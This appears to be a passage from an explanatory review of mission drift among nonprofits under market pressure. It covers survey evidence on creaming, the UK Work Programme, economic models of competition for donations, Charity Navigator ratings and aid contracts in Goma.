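Suykens and colleagues then related the answers from 935 organizations to several kinds of market pressure, filling in missing answers with statistical estimates. The table shows how much the nine-point creaming score changes with each step in a factor when the other factors are held constant.

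| Factor | Range | Change per step | Clear link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition for resources | 3 to 12 | +0.13 | Yes |
| Commercial income | 0 to 100% | +0.01 per percentage point | Yes |
| Use of business management tools | 0 to 38 | −0.03 | Yes |
| Government treats it as a contractor | 1 to 5 | +0.06 | No |
| Government controls its output | 1 to 5 | +0.11 | No |

Moving from the least to the most competition would raise the score by about 1.2 points, and moving from no commercial income to only commercial income would raise it by roughly one point. Both effects are modest, and all the factors together, including the controls, explain 11% of the variation. Management tools such as performance indicators were associated with less creaming, contrary to what the researchers expected.

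Belgian and Swedish nonprofits scored about a point and 0.8 points lower than American ones, which also reported the most competition. Social service organizations scored half a point lower than others, and those that did more political advocacy also scored lower. The number of professionals relative to volunteers made no clear difference, and neither did the emphasis an organization put on delivering services, civic engagement or building community. Suykens and colleagues report that older nonprofits cream more. (The age scale as printed runs from old to young, which would imply the reverse, but the sample's average age suggests that they flipped it for the analysis.)

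The estimated effect of government control per step is nearly as large as that of competition but less certain, so the survey does not rule out a link. The survey question also covered any control over output, from a yearly form to a contract that pays only if targets are met. Suykens and colleagues suggest that the design of a contract may matter more than the amount of control, which fits the case studies below.

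The paper calls its findings a "universal warning" about marketization, which seems too strong for one survey question. Managers may not notice creaming or may prefer not to admit it, so the reported figure of one in five could be too low. But a sports club that concentrates on people who live nearby might agree with the statement without neglecting anyone it was set up to serve. The same person rated both competition and creaming, so managers who are generally pessimistic could rate both high and create a link between them. Fewer than one in five of the organizations contacted completed the survey. It was also conducted only once, so it cannot show whether competition came before creaming.

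### Results for beneficiaries: the UK Work Programme

A funder who pays for results, such as children learning to read or unemployed people finding work, doesn't need to care how a charity classifies its costs. But measuring results can cause drift once money depends on the measure, as happened in the Work Programme, a British government scheme that paid contractors to get unemployed people into jobs.

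According to the research that Suykens and colleagues review, several features of the scheme worked together. The government awarded very large contracts covering the whole process of finding someone work. Many nonprofits lacked the staff for these contracts or would not take the financial risk, so for-profit companies became much more prominent. Bidders offered discounts to win market share. The government paid contractors by results and let them decide whom to help and how.

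An example with invented numbers shows why this leads to creaming. Suppose a contractor earns £4,000 for each client who finds a job and can spend £1,000 helping each client. For a clerk who has just lost a job, the help raises the chance of finding one by 40 percentage points, which is worth £1,600 to the contractor. For someone who has been out of work for a year, it adds 30 points, worth £1,200. For someone in poor health with no recent work, it adds 10 points, worth £400. The contractor therefore makes money by helping the first two clients but loses money by helping the third.

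If the contractor had won its contract by offering a 25% discount, the fee would be £3,000 and the same help would be worth £1,200, £900 and £300. Only the clerk would then be worth helping. The contractor also collects the fee for anyone who would have found work without help, which gives it another reason to enroll as many such people as it can.

Interviews suggest that managers understood this well. According to Suykens and colleagues' summary, Greer, Schulte and Symon compared Britain and Germany and found creaming in both countries, along with "parking," which means keeping difficult clients on the books and doing little for them. One manager explained that "you park by identifying the people you can't help and ignore." Staff sorted clients with quick standard procedures. Some employers paid staff a low basic wage plus a bonus for each job placement, which gave them the same incentive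 as the company. In Australia, Gallet found that Christian employment services under similar contracts narrowed their help from a client's whole situation to the items the contract paid for.

These studies rest on interviews and a few programs, so they can't establish how common creaming is, but they show how it works much more clearly than the survey can. They also show that a count of results isn't enough to judge whether a contractor helped. A funder also needs to know how many of the contractor's clients would have found work anyway, and how many of the hardest to place got any help at all.

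All of these indicators may miss other kinds of drift. To protect a grant, a charity might stop criticizing the government yet keep the same budget, mission statement and clients.

### Telling drift from sound adaptation

A nonprofit can also fail its mission by never changing. Suykens and colleagues cite two earlier works on this point. Minkoff and Powell (2006) showed that nonprofit missions are far from static, and saw the manager's problem as adapting "without robbing a nonprofit of its compass and values." Grimes, Williams and Zhao (2019) argued that what looks like drift can be a response to a changing environment that helps the organization last. An organization that depends on unpredictable politics, funders and clients may have to change what it does to serve anyone.

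This is a good argument against treating every change as a failure. It is less useful for judging a particular change, because responding to the environment includes responding to funders, and an organization can last a long time by doing whatever they will pay for.

A reasonable first test is whether the people named in the old mission still need help and whether anyone still provides it. If they no longer need it, or another organization now provides it better, the change of mission is probably sound. If the need remains and the organization has left it unmet, the next question is whether it would have made the same change if doing so had brought in no extra money. Managers will usually say yes, so records from the time, such as board papers, are better evidence. They can show which alternatives the organization rejected and whether the change came before or after a funder's offer.

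Parking clearly fails this test. Contractors had taken responsibility for people who still needed work, and ignored them because of the fee. A lender whose average loan rises because its old clients have prospered passes, provided it still accepts new poor clients. The polio charity does well on the first part of the test but worse on the second, because its planners chose to work on birth defects partly for the cause's appeal to donors.

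Drift is hard to judge when a lender uses profitable clients to subsidize poor ones. Suppose a lender with 10,000 clients, all poor, grows to serve 12,000 poor clients and 20,000 better-off ones. The poor now make up only 37.5% of its clients, but 2,000 more of them get loans. If the better-off clients pay for those extra loans, the change serves the mission. Mersland and Strøm report an argument by McIntosh and Wydick that this arrangement is fragile, because competitors will go after the profitable clients, and a lender that loses them can no longer afford the unprofitable ones. Mersland and Strøm doubt this because it assumes a fixed number of clients, whereas the number of borrowers in their sample grew by 44% a year. That growth cannot continue indefinitely, so the argument may apply better to a mature market.

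### Which studies show selection

Few of these studies test for selection, which requires relating a trait such as loan size to later growth or survival. Some also cannot test for adaptation because they do not follow the same organizations over time.

*Serve or Conserve* comes closest to a study of survival. It followed 196 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area from 2005 to 2015. Charities that did strategic planning were less likely to become insolvent in the recession, and those oriented toward the needy spent more. If the extra spending had also made charities more likely to fail, that would be selection against the mission, but the link the study reports with insolvency is for planning.

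| Evidence | Selection | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues | No, only survivors | Yes, in mission statements |
| Mersland and Strøm | No | No rise in loan size to explain |
| Serrano-Cinca and colleagues | No, growth not studied | No clear link within lenders |
| Suykens and colleagues, survey | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| Work Programme case studies | Partly, through who won contracts | Yes, in how staff treated clients |
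| *Serve or Conserve* | Of planning, not of the mission | Partly, in spending |

The Work Programme is the best evidence of selection in this group. Organizations that could bear the risk and offer discounts won the contracts, and many nonprofits that could not lost their place in the field. But nobody measured how much of the creaming came from this change of contractors and how much came from pressure on the ones that stayed.

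Mersland and Strøm's finding is weaker evidence against selection than it looks. They note that their average could fall because individual lenders changed or because lenders with smaller loans joined the sample later. Their average also counts every lender equally, as the plain average did for the five tutoring charities, so it would not change if lenders with large loans outgrew the rest.

The study of commercial lenders found slight evidence of such a shift. After controlling for the previous year's share, being commercial added 0.4 percentage points to a lender's share of its country's microfinance borrowers. The average share was 0.9%. This suggests that commercial lenders were gaining market share. But the calculation holds assets constant, so it does not measure growth in the resources a lender controls. It also does not test whether lenders with larger loans grew faster.

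MIX Market records lenders' assets and average loan size by year, which would allow a more direct test. A researcher could replace mission share with loan size in the Price equation and calculate the selection term for each country. However, reporting is voluntary, and the data don't distinguish lenders that stopped reporting from those that closed.

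## Modeling what competition for donations rewards

The data on charities and microfinance lenders don't settle whether money tends to flow away from the mission. Economists have also modeled the question by assuming how donors, managers and founders behave and working out what competition would do. The models show which assumptions lead to drift, though not whether drift happens. A funder can then compare those assumptions with how real donors behave.

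### Free entry and the cost of asking

Suppose a household gives $20 a year to tutoring charities, split equally among all the charities that send it a letter, and each letter costs $2. A lone charity has $18 left for children. With five charities, each receives $4 and has $2 left after paying for its letter, so the children get $10 in all. A ninth charity would still receive $2.22 for its $2 letter, so it writes too. With ten, each charity receives only enough to pay for its letter, and nothing reaches the children, even if every charity is honest and devoted to them.

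In *Charitable Giving and "Excessive" Fundraising*, Rose-Ackerman (1982) modeled competition for donors among charities that differ in what she calls ideology. Donors prefer charities close to their own views, but learn about a charity only if it sends them a brochure. The brochures are truthful. Each manager wants as much money as possible after fundraising costs and assumes the other charities will not react.

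A charity sends brochures to a fraction *a* of a population of *m* people, at a cost of *v* each. The average gift per brochure, *x*(*a*), falls as *a* rises, because the charity writes to its best prospects first. It has left

$$R = a\,m\,[x(a)-v]$$

The manager keeps adding recipients until one more brochure brings in only what it costs. At that point the fundraising share, *w* = *v*/*x*, satisfies

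$$w = 1+\eta, \qquad \eta=\frac{a}{x}\frac{dx}{da}\le 0$$

If reaching 1% more people lowers the average gift by 0.6%, η is −0.6, and the manager does best by spending 40% of donations on brochures.

A new charity takes some gifts from charities with similar views, which lowers their average gift and usually raises their fundraising shares, though Rose-Ackerman notes that the share can occasionally fall. The first few newcomers may still increase the total available for services, since some donors find a charity they like better and give more. But a founder considers only whether her own brochures raise more than they cost, and ignores what they cost other charities. Entry therefore continues past the point where the total for services is highest. If founding a charity is free and there are enough willing founders, entry continues until fundraising shares approach 100%.

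Rose-Ackerman compares this to a congested highway, where each driver considers only his own driving time. In ordinary competitive markets, entry drives profits to zero, which is a sign of efficiency, but among charities it drives the money for services to zero.

Donors' dislike of fundraising need not prevent this. In Rose-Ackerman's second model, donors see last year's fundraising share and assume that the same fraction of their own gift will go to fundraising. Suppose a brochure costs $2 and people's gifts would range evenly from nothing to $6. The charity writes to everyone who would give at least $2, receives $4 on average, and so spends 50% on brochures. Donors learn this and halve their gifts. The largest gift is now $3, the average among people worth writing to is $2.50, and the fundraising share is 80%. When donors learn of that, the largest gift would be only $1.20, less than the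 price of a brochure, so the charity closes.

If gifts had ranged up to $20, the same reactions would have settled at a fundraising share of about 23%. Donors' dislike of fundraising therefore acts as selection. A charity with a low share attracts more gifts, which lowers its share further and lets it expand, while others shrink. This is the closest Rose-Ackerman comes to selection over time, and it favors a high mission share. But the charity that survived in this example had more generous supporters, while both charities paid the same for brochures and managed them equally well.

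Donors' dislike of high fundraising shares does not by itself stop new charities from entering, because a new charity has no record to judge. If donors assume that newcomers resemble existing charities, new ones keep entering and pushing fundraising shares up, although some older charities may keep a lower share. If donors assume that newcomers are wasteful, entry stops early, which leaves more money for services but a narrower range of charities.

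More sophisticated donors might credit a charity with the gifts its fundraising brings in from other people. They would value these gifts most if the money would otherwise have gone to private spending or to a cause they dislike. Rose-Ackerman finds that such donors tolerate more fundraising, which makes it easier for new charities to enter.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that someone will found a charity whenever its brochures would raise enough to cover their cost. Rose-Ackerman accepts that real charities do not come close to spending everything on fundraising. She attributes this to a limited supply of founders, donors' loyalty to charities they know, and other barriers to entry. The result also depends on the managers' goal, because a manager who counted gifts taken from similar charities as a loss would send fewer brochures. Joint fundraising drives are based on this reasoning.

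### When fundraising takes time from the project

Aldashev and Verdier (2010), in *Goodwill bazaar*, model charities in which each founder believes in her own project and divides her limited time between running it and raising money. In an article for VoxEU, Aldashev gives the example of an hour that could be spent on either appeal letters or vaccinating sick children.

*Brothers in Alms* (Aldashev, Marini and Verdier, 2014) has a related model in which a project's output is its funds multiplied by the time spent on it, so both are necessary. Suppose that *n* charities compete for a fixed pool of donations, which donors divide in proportion to each charity's fundraising time. (This rule is simpler than the one in either paper.) Each founder then does best to spend a fraction (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1) of her time on fundraising, which is a third with two charities and 47% with ten. The pool stays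 the same but less time goes to projects, so combined output is about a fifth lower with ten charities than with two.

Aldashev and Verdier likewise find that fundraising rises with the number of charities when the pool of donations is fixed. When the pool can grow and charities cooperate in attracting new donors, fundraising falls as their number rises, and too few charities enter. The simple version can show why. Suppose that every hour of fundraising adds the same amount to a pool that all the charities share equally. Each founder then spends 1/(*n* + 1) of her time raising money. With ten charities that is 9%, because nine tenths of what she raises goes to the others. The ten projects would together produce about three times as much if every founder spent half her time raising money, even though she would look less devoted to the mission.

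A single rival can also draw a charity into fundraising. Hagen and Rattsø (2024), in *Strategic interaction in the market for charitable donations*, study two charities that care only about their output, have fixed costs and receive no government grants. When one raises more money, the other loses donations, which leaves it with more managers' time relative to its funds. It then moves some of that time to fundraising as well.

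Competition can also make founders who care about their projects more likely to divert donations. Aldashev's article considers a founder who cares about her project but is tempted to pocket some of the money. If she has little time left for the project, an extra dollar does less good there, so taking it harms the mission less. In the fixed-pool version, a dollar does a fifth less good with ten charities than with two. According to *Bad NGOs* (Burani and Manna, 2026), in the full model with free entry, the same field may end up with either no diversion of funds or a great deal.

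### When only some donors check quality

In *Information, competition, and the quality of charities*, Krasteva and Yildirim (2016) ask what happens when some donors investigate charities and others don't. Their 2015 working paper gives the full model.

Any number of identical charities can enter by paying a set-up cost *k*. Before raising money, each charity chooses its quality *q* and spends *q* to achieve it, perhaps on planning and staff training. Each donor has one unit of wealth. Informed donors, whose combined wealth is *I*, see every charity's quality and give to the best one. Uninformed donors, whose combined wealth is *U*, each pick a charity at random. Charities try to maximize what they have left after costs, and a charity with nothing left cancels its program.

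A donor divides her wealth between private spending *x* and a gift *g* to maximize *x*^ρ + *qg*^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The best gift is

$$g(q)=\frac{q^r}{1+q^r}, \qquad r=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

where *r* measures how readily donors swap private spending for giving. With *r* = 2, a donor gives half her wealth to a charity of quality 1 and 80% to one of quality 2. She gives nothing to one of quality zero.

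New charities enter until each one's share of the uninformed gifts just covers the set-up cost. These two amounts cancel, so each charity's net payoff depends only on the contest for informed donors. The winner nets *Ig*(*q*) − *q*, while a loser that invested in quality has a net loss of *q*.

No charity can settle on a predictable quality, because a rival could offer slightly more and take all the informed gifts. In equilibrium, each charity chooses at random from a range of qualities. It will do this only if every quality in the range gives the same average result, which must be zero because a charity that offers nothing just breaks even.

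Let *F*(*q*) be the probability that a charity's quality is *q* or lower. A charity offering *q* beats all *n* − 1 rivals with probability *F*(*q*)^(*n*−1), so breaking even on average requires

$$F(q)^{n-1}\,I\,g(q)-q=0$$

Substituting the formula for *g*(*q*) and solving gives

$$F(q)=\left(\frac{q+q^{1-r}}{I}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

This holds from the lowest positive quality offered, (*r* − 1)^(1/*r*), up to the quality at which a charity certain to win would only break even. Charities never choose a quality between zero and that lowest positive one, because the informed gifts would be too small to justify the cost. *F* at the lowest positive quality is therefore the chance that a charity offers zero quality.

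Take *r* = 2 and *I* = 4. An organization that wins with quality 2 receives 3.2 from the informed donors, so it needs to win 62.5% of the time to recover its cost of 2. With one rival, that rival must offer less than 2 in 62.5% of cases. With nine rivals, all nine must offer less than 2 at once in 62.5% of cases, so each must do so about 95% of the time.

The chance of offering nothing follows in the same way. The lowest positive quality is 1. An organization that offers it receives 2 from the informed donors if it wins, so it must win half the time. It wins only if every rival offers nothing, so a single rival must offer nothing half the time. With two rivals, each must do so with probability √0.5, or about 71%.

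| Charities | Chance that a given charity offers nothing | Chance that all offer nothing | Average quality of the best | Fraction of wealth uninformed donors give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 2.03 | 51% |
| 3 | 71% | 35% | 1.71 | 24% |
| 5 | 84% | 42% | 1.51 | 8% |
| 10 | 93% | 46% | 1.39 | 2% |

Adding charities reduces the average number that offer anything, from 1 with two charities to 0.74 with ten. As the number of charities grows without limit, the fraction that offer nothing approaches 100%, the chance that all of them offer nothing approaches 50%, and the average quality of the best one approaches 1.29.

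The number of charities rises in this model because entry becomes cheaper. If the uninformed donors also have a combined wealth of 4, the set-up cost must be about 1.02 for two charities to enter, 0.33 for three, and less than 0.01 for ten. It has to fall this far because uninformed donors give less as the number of charities grows, and more charities share their gifts. Only the winner runs a program, so with ten charities uninformed donors give little because they know they have one chance in ten of picking it.

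In the model, cheaper entry leaves every donor worse off. Informed donors lose because the best charity is, on average, not as good. Uninformed donors lose for the same reason and also because they are less likely to find the best charity. On the model's scale, a donor who gives nothing has a well-being of 1, while an uninformed donor has 1.43 with two charities and only 1.01 with ten.

Having more donors who are informed would help. If *I* were 8 instead of 4, the chance that a charity offers nothing would fall from 50% to 25% with two charities, and from 93% to 86% with ten. But charities also need uninformed donors, whose gifts pay the set-up costs. If every donor checked quality, charities would on average only break even on the contest and could not afford to enter. When checking takes effort, too few donors choose to become informed, because each ignores the benefit to other donors.

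Krasteva and Yildirim also consider charities that care about quality for its own sake, and find the same result. They assume that such a charity values the money it has left, multiplied by a number that rises with quality. When the money left averages zero, the multiplier makes no difference. A founder who would put her own savings into a good program might well behave differently.

### Who starts a charity when there is more money

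All the founders in these models are alike. In *Small is Beautiful*, Aldashev, Jaimovich and Verdier (2018) let motives differ and ask which founders enter when donations increase. The details here come from an earlier version, *When Warm Glow Burns* (2014).

In the model, half the population is motivated by helping others and half by money. Everyone chooses between running a private firm and founding a nonprofit. Donors give a fixed fraction of their income because they enjoy giving. Every nonprofit receives the same amount, and nobody monitors how its founder uses it. Founders motivated by helping others take no pay and care only about what their project achieves, though each additional dollar achieves less than the one before. Founders motivated by money take all the donations as salary.

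Suppose the project's output is the square root of its funds. A nonprofit that collects 0.25 is worth 0.5 to a motivated founder and 0.25 to a selfish one. If it collects 4, it is worth 2 to the motivated founder and 4 to the selfish one. Selfish founders value donations more than motivated founders do once each nonprofit collects more than 1.

Private incomes then determine who enters. If a private firm pays 0.5, motivated people will found nonprofits as long as each collects at least 0.25, while selfish people need 0.5. Once enough motivated founders enter, the pool is split so many ways that each nonprofit collects too little to attract selfish people. If a private firm pays 2, selfish people need 2 but motivated people need 4, so only selfish people enter, and a richer or more generous society can therefore end up with worse charities.

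Foreign aid can have the same effect. In one version of the model, a little aid raises the total output of nonprofits because motivated founders have more to spend. Beyond a threshold, selfish founders replace them all and output drops to zero. With still more aid, some motivated founders return. Aldashev, Jaimovich and Verdier suggest this could explain why many studies find that individual aid projects work while studies of whole countries often find no benefit.

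The sudden switch depends on the rather extreme assumption that project money has diminishing returns but personal luxury does not. If both diminished at the same rate, the two kinds of founder would value donations equally and this sorting would disappear. The switch also depends on donors ignoring results. If donors give more when they expect nonprofits to do more good, selfish founders can no longer make up the whole sector, but they still make up a large part of it once donations are high enough. More transparency about spending does not clearly solve the problem. In *The Dark Side of Transparency*, Aldashev, Jaimovich and Verdier (2023) find that it reduces diversion of funds but also puts pressure on nonprofits that are hard to monitor to give up their missions.

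A larger pool of donations is also different from tougher competition for the same pool. In a version of the model where nonprofits must work for their donations, motivated founders spend half their time on fundraising and selfish ones spend all of theirs. The effort deters some selfish people, and motivated ones take their place. In Aldashev and Verdier's model, where all founders have the same motives, tougher competition increases diversion by changing how founders behave once in charge. In the same field, competition could both discourage people who want the money and tempt the remaining founders to divert donations.

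### What would make competition improve quality

Burani and Manna reach a more hopeful result, that quality rises when more charities enter. Their charities work on different problems, such as disaster relief or child malnutrition. Donors see the quality of every project before giving, but they also prefer some problems to others. A slightly better charity therefore attracts only a few more donors, and a slightly worse one keeps those who care most about its cause. When more charities enter, each has rivals with more similar projects, so donors switch more readily and an improvement in quality attracts more of them. Charities respond by paying staff larger bonuses for good work, which improves quality.

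Unlike Krasteva and Yildirim's model, this one assumes both that all donors see quality and that they respond to it gradually. The gradual response is needed because a field where every donor gave to the single best charity could not cover its set-up costs.

But competition also increases staff misconduct in this model. Burani and Manna had in mind the scandal over Oxfam's staff in Haiti, which cost the British charity about £16 million within months. Donors cannot see misconduct, but they can see how closely a charity monitors its staff, and they give in proportion. With two charities, each attracts half of the potential donations, so raising the chance of catching misconduct by ten percentage points brings in 5% of the pool. With ten charities, it brings in only 1% for the same monitoring cost, so each charity monitors less. The increase in quality gives no charity an advantage, because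 all of them improve equally. Competition increases misconduct when good work makes misconduct easier, as when aid workers gain local people's trust, or when the two are unrelated.

### Equilibrium choices and selection over time

These models assume that charities value their revenue or the output of their own projects. They describe an equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by choosing differently. Apart from Rose-Ackerman's remarks on market share, they don't cover which charities grow over time.

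Selection can still produce the same result, as in Alchian's argument about firms, if growth depends on the quantity that managers maximize in the model. If charities with more money left after fundraising grow faster, a population of managers with fixed habits would drift toward the number of brochures that Rose-Ackerman's managers choose by calculation. Under the Price equation, that drift would be selection, while existing charities' response to newcomers would be adaptation.

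The worked case with informed and uninformed donors shows that the selection term can be misleading. In equilibrium, charities break even on average at every quality they choose. If growth depended on surplus, selection would therefore be neutral on average, even though 93% of charities offer no service. If growth followed donations instead, selection would seem to favor quality, because a charity offering *q* must receive *q* + *k* on average to break even. A funder could correctly report that better charities attract more money, even though the extra donations only cover the cost of higher quality and almost all charities in the field offer no service.

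Suppose instead that each charity's quality were a fixed trait. If more charities offered nothing than in the equilibrium mix, a good charity would win more often, run a surplus and attract imitators. If fewer offered nothing, investing in quality would lose money on average, and charities that offered nothing would spread. Selection would therefore push the population toward the same mix, although it might keep cycling around that mix without settling there.

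Selection and equilibrium choice lead to different outcomes when growth depends on something that managers in the models don't want. Rose-Ackerman's managers maximize the money they have for services this year and then spend it all. A charity that held some back for next year's fundraising would do less for its clients now but might outgrow charities run that way, as the fifth tutoring charity did. Selection could then damage the mission more than any of these equilibria would.

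Competition over several years could also work against selfish founders. A founder who takes every dollar home leaves her charity nothing to grow with. She survives in the model of founders' motives because donors keep giving her as much as they give other founders. Over time she would build up a record of achieving nothing, and whether that reduced her donations would depend on how many donors looked at it.

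## Checking what funders reward in practice

In the models of charity competition, outcomes depend heavily on what donors know. In Krasteva and Yildirim's model, only some donors check quality, and charities may mostly offer nothing. In Burani and Manna's, every donor can see how good the charities are, so the charities improve. Real funders presumably fall between these two cases. The useful measure is their *targeting accuracy*, how reliably they direct money to organizations that serve the mission. Giving at random has zero targeting accuracy, and carefully studying the wrong figure may not raise it.

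### How many donors look, and what they see

The most widely used charity ratings in the United States come from Charity Navigator, a website founded in 2001 that awards up to four stars. Mayo (2021), in *Navigating the Notches*, reports that 8.5 million people visited it in 2019, roughly 5% of Americans who give to charity. This is only a rough guide to how many donors look for information, because some visitors probably gave nothing, while other donors heard about a rating in the news or checked a charity in some other way.

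From 2011, the score behind the stars combined a mark for financial health (*F*) with one for accountability and transparency (*A*), each out of 100:

$$\text{Score}=100-\sqrt{\frac{(100-F)^2+(100-A)^2}{2}}$$

A charity that scores 90 on both measures gets 90 overall, but one that scores 80 and 100 gets only about 86, so a high score on one measure doesn't fully make up for a low score on the other.

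The financial mark rises with the share of spending that goes to programs and falls with administrative and fundraising costs. It also rises when program spending grows and when fundraising costs are low relative to donations. A charity with a successful fundraising office can do well on these last two measures. The accountability mark starts at 100 and loses points for failings such as having no independent board. Neither mark measures whether the charity's clients are better off.

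Most charities had no rating at all. Charity Navigator rated about 9,000 of more than 1.5 million, and required at least $1 million in yearly revenue and seven years of tax filings. It also required a charity to spend at least 1% of its budget on fundraising, which ruled out any that relied entirely on word of mouth. (In 2020 it announced plans to rate more than 150,000 a year.)

### What a fourth star is worth

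Mayo used tax filings from 2002 to 2019 and a 2016 change in the rating formula, and found that moving from three stars to four was associated with 6% more contributions in the following period, and 11% more at smaller charities. Yörük (2016) had estimated 20% for smaller charities by comparing those just above a threshold with those just below it. Mayo thinks that method overstates the effect, because charities that are good at getting over a threshold may also be good at attracting donations.

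Even 6% is surprisingly large if only 5% of donors look at the ratings. If the website's users supply 5% of a charity's contributions, they would have to more than double their gifts to raise the total by 6%. More likely, the star also influences people who never visit the site, since many charities advertise their ratings. Mayo's figure for contributions also includes government grants.

A 6% gain is a weak selective force, though. Suppose half the money in a field belongs to four-star charities with a mission share of 0.85, and the other half to three-star charities with a mission share of 0.75. If the fourth star adds 6% to a charity's budget, the selection term in the Price equation is about +0.0015, a rise of 0.15 percentage points in the average mission share. The fifth tutoring charity lowered its field's average by nearly twice as much in a single year. It also kept growing every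 year, whereas a charity that keeps its fourth star probably doesn't gain another 6% each year.

Charities respond to the thresholds too. If they didn't, about as many would score just above a threshold as just below it. Mayo found more just above, especially at the four-star threshold. Charities close to a threshold scored about two points higher than they would have under a rating without thresholds. To gain that much through administrative savings alone, a charity would have to halve its administrative budget.

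Charities cut spending on administration and fundraising, but some also misreported or relabeled their expenses. The cuts raise the actual mission share, provided they don't damage the service. Relabeling raises only the reported share, and a funder who puts reported shares into the Price equation will count that increase as adaptation toward the mission. Mayo argues that a continuous score would give more charities a reason to improve, though each would change less.

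### How much of the budget reaches the service

*Competing for Donations* (Muñoz-Sobrado, 2023) estimates that "leakage", the share of American charities' budgets not spent directly on providing their services, reached 40% in 2014. Leakage includes administration and advertising. This estimate would put the average mission share at about 60%, well below the 85% of the frugal tutoring charities.

Some of this spending is necessary, since someone has to pay the tutors on time and check that they are safe with children. A figure for one year also cannot show drift.

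Leakage was higher at charities with low ratings, and charities with high ratings had larger market shares. The rating formula produces part of both results, so they don't by themselves show that donors reward low leakage. The formula deducts points for administrative and fundraising costs, so charities with high leakage will tend to have low ratings whatever donors do. It also compares fundraising costs with donations, so attracting more money improves a charity's rating. A large market share may also date from long before the rating.

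Muñoz-Sobrado also estimates that leakage rises when tax incentives increase total donations, because charities compete harder for a larger pool. If so, the larger pool offsets less of the drift than it would if the mission share stayed constant. The estimate comes from a simulated change in tax rules, so it depends on the model being roughly right about how charities behave.

In *Inter-Charity Competition and Efficiency*, Lohse and Scharf explain why competition removes charities with high leakage less reliably than it removes inefficient firms. A firm that wastes money has to charge more than its rivals or make a loss. A charity usually has no price that would reveal the waste, and it can stay open as long as its income covers its fixed costs. Its manager may value the charity's own work enough to continue even when another charity could do more with the money. Donors who know which charity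 is best may also fail to coordinate their giving to it, and many care more about other things than about efficiency.

### What happens when a rival raises more money

Few American nonprofits close, so their number has risen faster than donations. Gayle and Harrison (2026) studied how this affects fundraising in *Competition and Nonprofit's Strategic Responses*. They used tax filings from 47,889 nonprofits in about 10,500 local markets from 1989 to 2003, a period mostly before Charity Navigator existed. They estimated how donors divide their money among nonprofits, then calculated how one nonprofit's fundraising affects the return on another's.

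A rival's appeal might make donors more aware of hungry children and so more receptive to the next letter about them, or it might make them tired of being asked. Gayle and Harrison found that rivals' appeals lowered the return on fundraising for the vast majority of pairs. This implies that a nonprofit that wants as much money as possible after costs should cut its fundraising when a rival increases its own, whereas Hagen and Rattsø's model predicts that it will increase its fundraising too.

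Gayle and Harrison also simulated a market with one nonprofit removed. Each of the others spent more on fundraising, but the total fell. For example, if ten charities spend $50,000 each and one leaves, the rest might each spend $52,000, reducing the total from $500,000 to $468,000. Coordinated fundraising also reduced the total. Competition between fields, such as education and health, was weaker than competition within a field, but the effects across fields together accounted for 10–40% of the change in fundraising.

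Gayle and Harrison's result depends a good deal on the kind of model they used. In its simplest version, the extra share of donations that a charity gains from more fundraising is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is its current share. A rival's fundraising lowers *s*, and if *s* is below one half, *s*(1 − *s*) falls too, making the charity's own fundraising less productive. Few charities hold half of the potential donations in their area, so a model of this type would tend to imply that rivals discourage each other's fundraising. Gayle and Harrison's version is more flexible, but they still infer charities' reactions from donors' behavior and the assumption that charities maximize net revenue.

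If the result is right, it complicates the tutoring example, in which the four frugal charities kept their fundraising constant while the fifth one grew. Had they reacted as Gayle and Harrison's nonprofits do, they would have spent less on fundraising and might have put the difference into tutoring. This adaptation would have raised each one's mission share, and with it the average. But the fifth charity would probably have taken money from them even faster, and that selection would have lowered the average.

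It matters whether fundraising takes money from other charities, and Lohse and Scharf consider the question unsettled. Giving in the United States stayed at about 2% of GDP from 2002 to 2017, even though fundraising methods improved. Lohse and Scharf point out that this fits the idea that donors have a fixed budget for charity and that appeals only change which charities receive it. But nobody knows how much donors would have given if the methods had not improved.

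Disaster appeals offer a better test because charities don't choose when disasters happen. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022) studied such appeals and found, in Gayle and Harrison's summary, that total donations rose. Donations to other charities also rose at first and then fell, with a net effect of about zero, so the appeals brought in new money and took little from other charities. Ordinary fundraising may well take more from rivals, because it lacks the weeks of free publicity that a disaster such as an earthquake gets.

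### Relief contracts in Goma

Governments and international agencies fund a large part of the aid sector by contract. In 1995, US government contracts supplied 62% of the revenue of CARE's American branch and 54% of Save the Children's. Officials who manage such contracts should be able to learn more about the work than donors who answer a fundraising letter, but Cooley and Ron (2002) argue in *The NGO Scramble* that short contracts and the threat of replacement give aid groups good reasons to hide problems from their funders.

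Contracts for relief in wars usually last three to six months. A group has to hire staff, rent offices and lease equipment before it can start, and it usually needs further contracts to recover these costs. Its headquarters also receives an overhead fee, set as a percentage of each contract. A group that spent $150,000 to set up and received an $80,000 fee from each three-month contract would still be $70,000 short after the first. If reporting a problem puts the renewal at risk, the group has a strong reason to delay the report until it has recovered its costs. By then, it also has staff and a head office that depend on the next contract.

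Cooley and Ron's main example is Goma, a town in what was then Zaire. About 800,000 Rwandan refugees, mostly Hutus, lived in camps around it after the 1994 genocide. More than 200 aid groups arrived and competed for over $1 billion in relief contracts. The Hutu forces responsible for the genocide also regrouped there. They recruited in the camps, sold some of the relief supplies and used the area as a base for attacks on Rwanda.

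Cooley and Ron drew on 35 discussions with staff of a respected nonprofit, which they call Refugee Help to conceal its identity. Overhead fees from Goma paid for about 13% of its headquarters' costs at the peak of the crisis. According to one manager, visitors from headquarters mostly asked how many contracts the group had, when they ran out, and who else was bidding. Refugee Help never held an internal conference or wrote a position paper on the diversion of aid. Nobody had forbidden work on the subject, but a former manager said, "I was never asked to work on it either."

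Protest also looked pointless. During a security crisis in one camp, another aid group signaled that it would take over Refugee Help's contract immediately if Refugee Help stopped distributing aid even briefly. The UN refugee agency, which awarded many of the contracts, wanted a smooth operation and feared it would lose international support in a public row, so it lobbied the UN Security Council quietly. The main funder was therefore rewarding groups that delivered supplies without trouble, and it had its own reasons not to ask where the supplies went.

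The Belgian section of Médecins Sans Frontières protested by refusing to bid for new contracts in Goma, giving up the income, and campaigning for limits on the militants' presence. This is a clear case of selection, because the money stayed with groups that kept quiet, whatever their staff thought of the militants.

It is harder to say whether the groups that stayed had drifted. Refugee Help was keeping people alive, and Cooley and Ron accept that it might have stayed even after a full internal debate. Its staff also feared violence from the militants, which would have discouraged protest even without competition. According to a National Academies publication, the practices of aid groups don't explain even most of what went wrong in the Rwandan camps. The interviews better support the narrower claim that competition made Refugee Help less willing to speak out and weakened any threat it could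 make to withdraw.

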